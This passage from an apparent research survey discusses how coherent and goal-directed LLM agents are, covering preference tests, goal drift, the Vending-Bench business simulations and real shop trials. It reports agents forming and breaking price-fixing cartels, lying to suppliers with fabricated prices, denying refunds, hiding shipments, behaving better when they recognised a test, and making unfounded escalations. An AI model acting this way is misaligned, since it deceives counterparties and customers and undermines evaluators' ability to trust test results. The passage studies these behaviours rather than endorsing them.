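The limits the researchers describe matter more for agents with open-ended mandates. Their method requires a known right answer, so it can't measure how a model pursues an open-ended or hidden goal. They also believe the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they expect a different result where it doesn't. As a model improves, its variance and the gap between its behavior and its training objective both shrink. But improvement doesn't close the gap between that objective and what the developers intended, so this gap would eventually account for most of the error.

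For example, if developers rewarded a shop agent only for profit, further training could make it better at misleading suppliers. Its owner would see the same fault in every run. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training objectives. We can't infer from their experiments how often agents will use methods that nobody requested.

Their results do not support a fixed limit on language models either. With such a limit, variance would stop falling, but in these experiments bias and variance both fell as models improved. The share of the error due to variance did not reliably fall, but the worked example shows that a much better agent can have a larger share.

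### Consistency in stated preferences

More capable models made more orderly choices between imagined outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave pairs of these events to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as having no preference.

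One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

Another check was whether a single ranking could explain all of a model's choices. The researchers gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ, to allow for some randomness. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

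P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. For example, if the average for x is higher by 1 and both values of σ² are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

Some of the tests were closer to planning. In 20 small scenarios, different starting situations had different chances of leading to a good or bad ending, such as a 70% chance of the good ending from one start and 20% from another. More capable models valued the starting situations more closely in line with their likely endings. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it probably depended on what the models knew about causes and effects. This counts somewhat against Sarah Constantin's view that language models know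 only which events tend to appear together in text. But valuing a situation for its consequences in a questionnaire is much easier than working toward those consequences for months.

The link between preferences and free choices was weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

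The paper's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, and a repost of that article pointed readers to criticisms of the original paper by Nostalgebraist, Olli and others. One objection is that the models may have misunderstood the prompt, which describes two states of the world and could be read as a question about which piece of news the model would rather hear. When one critic reworded the options so that each also included what would happen to the other group, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker.

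Mazeika replied that the preferences had been stable across the team's own rewordings and at different points in long records of coding work. Both sides could be partly right, because rewording might leave a model's ranking roughly the same but greatly change how much more it values one item than another. A claim such as "ten lives for one" depends on the size of that difference.

The format also hides the difference between having no preference and being indifferent, which Elliott Thornley's argument depends on. A model with no preference between two outcomes still had to answer "A" or "B", so it might split its answers evenly and appear indifferent. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a small bonus to one option, like the extra dollar with the Fabergé egg, and seeing whether the model still split its answers.

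In a further test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. The models didn't have to act on their answers. More capable models disliked large reversals more. This is the kind of attitude Nate Soares expects of systems that keep returning to a goal, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

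### Goal drift during a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal when they have to act on it. The agent manages investments for a fictional firm. It is instructed either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The profitable stocks and the low-emission stocks are separate groups, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. Each step covers one quarter. The agent also receives news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages all favor the other goal, but none of them orders the agent to switch.

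The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent puts into the right stocks than it does in a run without pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds each.

All four drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. The drift almost disappeared when the instructions also called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal.

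With the plain instruction to maximize profit, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, while the weaker two scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The stronger models may have taken the emails more seriously as evidence of what their employer wanted, until the instruction removed the doubt. A human manager whose investors kept complaining about pollution might reasonably conclude that the investors no longer wanted profit at any price. A less charitable explanation is that capability makes agents less steady.

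In a harder test, agents were instructed to pursue profit at first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell some of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

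To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies and tended to be worse in the models that had drifted most before. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

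This agrees with the self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues found, in which models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. It may also explain why an AutoGPT-style agent could drift from shoes to shoelaces even though its goal was still in the prompt.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original pressure test on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ten seeds each and very explicit instructions to maximize profit. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

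The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably corrected the portfolio. Several others seemed to identify the correct goal but failed to carry it out. When the models instead took over after 32 quarters followed by a planned change of goals, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten quarters. Others invested new money in the right stocks but kept the old ones.

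Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself after 15 quarters, rewriting an agent's standing instructions from profit to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did if it reasoned first. Qwen3-235B, and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, continued to pursue profit. This behavior could also come from an agent merely copying its own history, so it does not establish the attachment to a goal that worries Soares.

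Inherited drift was less of a problem in a simpler setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered, possibly because sorting a queue takes fewer decisions than managing investments. Drift is not always bad, since a low drift score here means that the agent kept favoring insured patients as instructed, and many people would prefer an agent that switched to treating the sickest first.

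Resisting outside pressure and recovering from a bad history are therefore separate abilities. Recovery matters whenever one model continues another's work, as when a business upgrades to a better model halfway through the year. Menon and colleagues advise developers to monitor an agent's context. Starting fresh with corrected notes might help more than switching to a better model that is given the whole record.

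### Whether agents use the abilities they have

An agent can stick to its goal and still not try very hard to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measured it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

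A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimeters on average, and an agent with its skill at measuring should reach 18. If it averages 17, its score is 2/3.

The researchers tested the parts of a task separately to find out what each model could do. In the tower task, an agent can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. A single measurement of a 10-centimeter block is typically off by about 1 centimeter, and the average of nine by about a third of a centimeter. In other tasks, agents had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task with three, four and five blocks, using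 30 seeds.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took more measurements when its only task was to estimate a block's height than when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a tower without taking them. The tower was not the best one available. The researchers found that the longer context did not explain the decline.

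Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o could follow a building plan almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. Across the eight models, ability and goal-directedness were not strongly related. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell short of full goal-directedness.

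These scores depend on measuring ability correctly. An agent might measure each block well but not realize how much precision the larger task requires, which would be poor planning rather than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The models may also have had competing aims from training, such as keeping answers short. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to current agents.

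*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It suggests combining tests of behavior with probes, which are simple programs that try to read an agent's beliefs and plans from the model's internal activity. This would help distinguish an agent that moves the wrong way because it has misread a map from one that knows the right way but doesn't take it.

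### Why these results do not contradict each other

"Coherence" means something different in each of these experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Errors in repeated attempts at one question | Fewer errors, but the rest are not reliably more consistent |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between many imagined outcomes | Choices fit a single ranking better |
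| Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues | Investments and the assigned goal during a long run | More resistance to pressure, but many still inherit drift |
| Everitt and colleagues | A skill used alone and within a larger task | No strong connection with ability |

The first two results, which look the most contradictory, come from measuring different things. Error-incoherence depends only on the makeup of a model's errors, while Mazeika and colleagues counted all of a model's choices. In the worked example, two attempts agree 28% of the time for the model that is right 40% of the time, and 81% of the time for the model that is right 90% of the time. The second model is much more consistent in the ordinary sense, even though its error-incoherence is higher (0.93 versus 0.60). As a model makes fewer errors, error-incoherence describes less of its behavior.

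A single agent running a shop could produce all four results. When asked, it always ranks profit above tidy shelves. It rarely sets a wrong price, and its mistakes differ each time. It ignores a supplier's emails urging it to stock only one brand, but keeps ordering that brand after taking over from a weaker agent that had favored it. It sets prices after only glancing at last week's sales, although it has a year of records and can analyze them.

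An owner would need a different fix for each of these faults. Asking the agent several times before it changes a price would catch most of the random mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the agent from ordering the favored brand, because every attempt would start from the same misleading history. Clearing the history might fix that, but it wouldn't make the agent study its sales records.

The experiments mostly tested persistence, plus some adaptation when the goal changed or an earlier agent had left problems behind. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025. None of the experiments required much strategy. In the test where agents pursued profit first in order to cut emissions later, the instructions included the plan and specified when to switch. Stakeholders pressured the agents by email, but nobody in the simulation competed or bargained with them.

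## Simulated businesses

A simulated business lets researchers give an agent an open-ended task without risking anyone's money. The agent decides what to buy, whom to buy from and what to charge, and each mistake leaves it less cash for the next decision. Researchers can also run the same year many times with different models, which they couldn't do with a real shop.

### The first Vending-Bench

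Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, simulated a vending machine business in *Vending-Bench*. They chose this business because each part of the work is easy. If an agent could do every part and still failed over several months, the cause was probably the length of the run.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with 12 slots. It can search the web, email wholesalers, check its stock and bank balance, and wait for the next day. It instructs a second agent, which plays a human worker, to do physical work such as filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weekday, season, weather and variety of products. The final score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

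At each step of the agent loop, the model receives the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It also has a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries and a vector database as external memory. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task played a single run for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window.

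| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. There was only one human run, so it's unclear how much people's results vary, but the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

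### How one run broke down

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong as follows:

1. **A misread delivery.** Sonnet ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it assumed they had arrived, but deliveries could come later in the day.
2. **A failed instruction.** It told the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reported that the goods weren't in storage.
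3. **A wrong explanation.** Sonnet could have checked again later. Instead it decided that the system had failed. It also misremembered the rules, and thought that ten days without a sale would end the business.
4. **Escalation.** It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent emails to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed.
5. **New "evidence".** The $2 fee kept leaving its account. Since Sonnet believed the business no longer existed, it concluded that someone was stealing the money and reported a cybercrime to the FBI.
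6. **The loop.** The program kept telling it to continue its mission. Sonnet replied, in one form or another, that the business was dead and the matter was now one for the police. It did this for hundreds of messages, with $476 still in the bank.

Several other models made the same mistake about deliveries and then failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action every day, eventually with one second's notice. For about 1,300 messages, one o3-mini run typed out the names of its commands instead of using them. A Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after hundreds of useless replies, when it reread an old email, found that the goods had arrived and began to sell them.

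This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues later measured with sums. By step 5, much of the history consisted of Sonnet's own emergency messages, so another one was a likely continuation. The original error would have delayed the business by a day at most. It became fatal because Sonnet failed to adapt, explaining each new fact in a way that protected its first mistake.

A full context window doesn't explain these breakdowns well. Across nine models, the correlation between the day a model's 30,000-token window filled and the day it stopped selling was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet's window was full after 51 days, but its sales continued until day 102. Haiku stopped selling after 8 days, although its window didn't fill until day 32.

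Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger memories. They tested only this one weak model, with five runs at each size, so the ranking could be partly luck. An agent on day 102 might also have failed because it had lost one important fact much earlier. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that the agents of the time mainly needed more memory. They didn't need more time to act either. When the researchers removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

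### A full year with dishonest suppliers

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. Every run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and agents are scored only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and deliver another, and even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can close, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

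Each row below gives the average final balance of a model that started with $500.

| Model | On the leaderboard by | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

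The best score tripled in a year. Through September, the record scores rose roughly linearly, by about $822 a month. The figure of about $63,000 sometimes shown beside these scores is an estimate of what good play could earn, not a human score. If the estimate is sound, Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of what was possible.

Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had made almost a year before. Running costs also vary widely. GPT-6 Sol's $14,428 was 93% of GPT-6 Astra's score, but a year with Sol cost $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra. Subtracting those fees shrinks Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

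### Which abilities improved

Agents improved most clearly in persistence. In the first Vending-Bench, every model on average stopped selling before the end of the run. According to Andon Labs, the top models in the second version keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Better notes and reminders may have helped between the two versions, but all the models in the second version have had them, so they don't explain the gains among those models. A longer context window doesn't explain the gains since November 2025 either, if *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* is right that the simulation trims every agent's history at 69,000 tokens. The most likely cause is therefore the models and their training.

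The other trait Andon Labs finds in the top models is getting good prices on goods, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. So among models that can keep a shop going, much of the difference in results now comes from the prices they pay. Suppose a can of soda sells for $2.50. An agent that buys it for $1.00 makes $1.50, while one that pays $1.40 makes $1.10, or 27% less on every can, however carefully it restocks.

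In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th at running a simulated vending-machine business, with $9,628, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more than its rivals for the same goods. This was partly a failure of strategy, because a large order ties up cash now in return for cheaper stock later. Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things, and Andon Labs thought caution explained only part of the poor result.

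The agent also has to adapt when a trusted supplier closes, by finding another before the machine is empty. Judging by their high scores, the best models usually manage this. A high balance is weaker evidence of long-range planning, because an agent that gets a low price in its first month and keeps reordering will benefit all year, even if it never plans more than a few weeks ahead.

The suppliers may also be too easy to persuade. If a language model plays the wholesaler, as in the first version, an agent might earn a discount that no human would give. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) removes this weakness. In its simulated online shop, a fixed program decides every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words. GPT-5.6 Sol still multiplied its starting money by about 14 in a year, the most of the 18 models tested, but it came 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went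 bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5 did so twice, as early as day 17, before any of its sales revenue had arrived, so recent agents can still fail at basic cash management. Success in a simulation may not carry over to real customers either. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money.

### Price-fixing and broken promises

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. Each agent faces competitors that react to what it does, unlike in METR's tasks and the stock-trading experiments.

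In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the same market. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Each agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to the blogger Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch.

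Sol could make more money in the short term by undercutting the agreed price. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and divide equally among the three machines when prices are equal. At the agreed price, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If a one-cent discount brings Sol two-thirds of the customers, Sol makes 60 × $0.64 = $38.40. The advantage lasts until the others notice and cut their prices too, and they then have less reason to believe Sol's next proposal.

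Sol finished first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 made about $3,200. Both leaders earned much less than they had on their own, when Sol averaged $9,619 and Opus 5 $11,182. (Several reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give the $11,182 as a result of the competition.)

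To trick the others, Sol had to predict how they would respond to an offer and to a price, and use both predictions. That is more strategy than any 2023 agent showed. But the plan was quite short, and models learn from text in which stories about cheating cartels are common. Stronger evidence of strategy would be an agent that kept an agreement for months because cheating would lose it more money later, then broke it near the end of the year, when its rivals had little time to respond.

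Agents have been making price-fixing agreements since at least February 2026. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel, according to the unofficial site Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively" from that company, and got a 40% discount. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

Models differ greatly in how often they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty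 times and always rejected it.

### Lies to suppliers

Models sometimes get a number wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

By this standard, Opus 5.5 still lied. In one run, it was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, on day 200, it multiplied each price it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged.

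These lies are good examples of consequentialist behavior. Opus 5.5 worked out a full list of false prices that were low enough to help and close enough to the real ones to be believable. A model that was only imitating the language of negotiation might have just claimed vaguely to have a better offer. Nobody had asked Opus 5.5 to lie, so the lies also count as unrequested means.

Agents can do well without such methods. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). But the newer GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate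 shipments.

Better behavior can cost a model money, but the scores don't measure how much. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 also gave up cartels and made less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels can't explain its lower score, which comes from runs without competitors to collude with. To measure how much honesty costs, researchers would have to compare the same model's earnings with and without a ban on lying.

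### What the agents were told, and what they suspected

Andon Labs gave each agent a name, an employer and an address in San Francisco, and presented the business as real. The company told each agent to maximize profits and said it would be judged solely on its "bank account balance". Andon Labs didn't ask for lies or cartels, but a human manager with the same instructions might also conclude that the owner didn't care about methods. The simulations show what models do under that kind of pressure, but experiments that vary the wording of the goal are a better way to measure how much of the conduct comes from the instructions.

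Some models realize that the business isn't real. Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. 新智元 points out that it was partly right, since Andon Labs does build such problems into the simulation.

This makes both the scores and the misconduct harder to interpret. A model that thinks it's playing a game may bluff more freely, because no real supplier loses anything. A model that thinks someone is testing its honesty may behave better than usual, and tests that tempt a model to cheat provide some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to such a test, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of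 attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it involved only one type of task. Still, an owner learns less from good behavior in a simulation that the model recognizes than from the same behavior in one that it doesn't.

### An online store where people did much better

In July 2026, *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported a less encouraging result for an online store than the top scores on Vending-Bench 2, which might suggest that keeping a business going is no longer a problem. The store's catalog is built from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba, with a year of actual demand for each one. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000, can offer up to 50 products at a time, and can act every 12 simulated hours.

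The team ran eight models in two agent loops, three times each, for 48 runs of 365 simulated days. One loop, ReAct, was minimal. The other, Hermes, added planning tools, code, longer-term memory and reusable written procedures. Three people who had never run an online store also played one simulated year each, spread over five days. Another comparison was a simple program that removed products with supply problems or no sales for a week and replaced them with products from the daily market report.

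| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Orders with a problem | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 15.7% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 9.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 10.7% | 7,257 |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 18.0% | 3,236 |

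The best of the 16 combinations of model and loop, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of the human average. Six did worse than the simple program. The human average comes from only three people, but all the models trailed it by a wide margin. Qwen3.7-Max's results varied so much between runs that its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be luck. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leaders on Vending-Bench 2.

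Some agents lost persistence. Qwen3.7-Max acted in 62% of its 12-hour periods in the first quarter of the year and 37% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store couldn't recover, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. Others kept working but acted on false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.8 thought that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product was independent of the others. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty places with 83 days left.

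The loop mattered more here than in METR's tests, where elaborate loops added little. Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53% higher in Hermes than in ReAct. Qwen3.7-Max's assets nearly tripled, Opus 4.8's rose 11.5% and Kimi K2.6's fell slightly. In MerchantBench, the agent must decide what to track, so planning tools and written procedures may help more than they do in tasks with complete instructions.

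### Whether delayed results explain the gap

In MerchantBench, an agent pays for each sale long before it knows how the sale turned out. Suppose it lists a fan for 60 yuan, and the supplier charges 40. When a customer orders one, the agent pays the supplier at once. The supplier may take two days to send the fan, and the carrier another three to deliver it. The customer's payment then arrives up to a week later, and a refund or bad review can take just as long. So the agent may wait almost 12 days to learn the outcome, with up to 24 chances to act in the meantime.

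Because of the delay, the agent can pay for only 50 fans with its 2,000 yuan before money starts coming in, so a popular product can use up all its cash. The delay also makes the fan look like a success until refunds arrive. The agent then has to connect the refunds with a decision it made many steps earlier and change that decision. Bad orders also lower the store's rating, and a drop from 3.9 to 3.7 would reduce demand for every product in the store by 20%.

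Agents differed in how well they handled products that caused bad outcomes. In the runs Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed nothing after refunds. The human participants also removed such products, but then looked for similar ones to keep the customers.

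Even so, a failure to learn from bad orders can't explain most of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower share of problem orders than the people, and a slightly better store rating. But the people did far more business, selling nearly five times as many orders as Qwen3.7-Max at about the same average price and with a smaller profit margin. The agents may have been protecting the profit on each sale when lower prices would have brought in more money overall.

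The people also changed their approach as their businesses grew. In the first three months, the products they offered cost them about 43 to 53 yuan on average. In the last three, when they had more cash, the average was 59 to 91 yuan, though they went back to cheaper goods when an expensive experiment failed. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 kept their prices fairly flat all year. The people also followed the seasons more closely than the models did, and made their largest profits in winter.

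Delays could still have held the agents back indirectly. To grow, an agent has to spend cash on products whose results arrive days later, and an agent that finds those results hard to interpret may choose to stay small. This may have happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, which worked almost without pause all year but sold only 996 orders. Shi and colleagues kept the delays the same in every run, so their data can't show whether delays limited growth. A version where refunds and payments arrived immediately could test this. If agents grew much faster, slow feedback would be a large part of the problem, but if they stayed just as small, it would be more likely that they weren't looking for ways to grow.

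## Open-ended goals with real money and real people

Customers in a simulated shop arrive according to a formula, but a real shop has to attract customers, who may haggle, lie, complain or never come. Since 2025, two small companies, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, have given agents real money and told them to make more of it. This goal resembles AutoGPT's own example of an agent that manages businesses to increase net worth. The trials varied widely in length and in how much people helped the agents.

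| Trial | Agent | Instruction | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Generate profits from an office shop | About a month, then a longer second phase | Stocked the shop and checked purchases |
| San Francisco store | Luna, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Open a store and make a profit | Since April 2026 | Signed the lease, employed the staff, worked in the store |
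| Stockholm café | Mona | Run the café | Since spring 2026 | Signed the lease and made the coffee |
| First Bottleneck trial | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Grow this business as much as possible, now" | 24 hours | Supplied a working app and accounts |
| Second Bottleneck trial | Seven models | "Make as much money as you can, starting now" | 72 hours | Supplied accounts and halted some runs |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Invent businesses and make the most profit | 77 hours | Supplied the platform and accounts |

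### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

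Claudius lost money. Its largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee requested as a joke and others then wanted too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

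Claudius's handling of discounts shows most clearly that it could recognize a failing policy and write a better one, but didn't stick to the new policy when customers asked for deals. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius was also trying to please whoever was talking to it, and that aim often overrode profit.

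Claudius also failed in a stranger way. On 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't do that, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realized that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. After explaining this to the staff, it went back to work.

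In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never recovered after reporting its daily fee to the FBI. Claudius persisted better, but it recovered only by inventing another false event that explained the earlier ones. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

### What changed in the second phase

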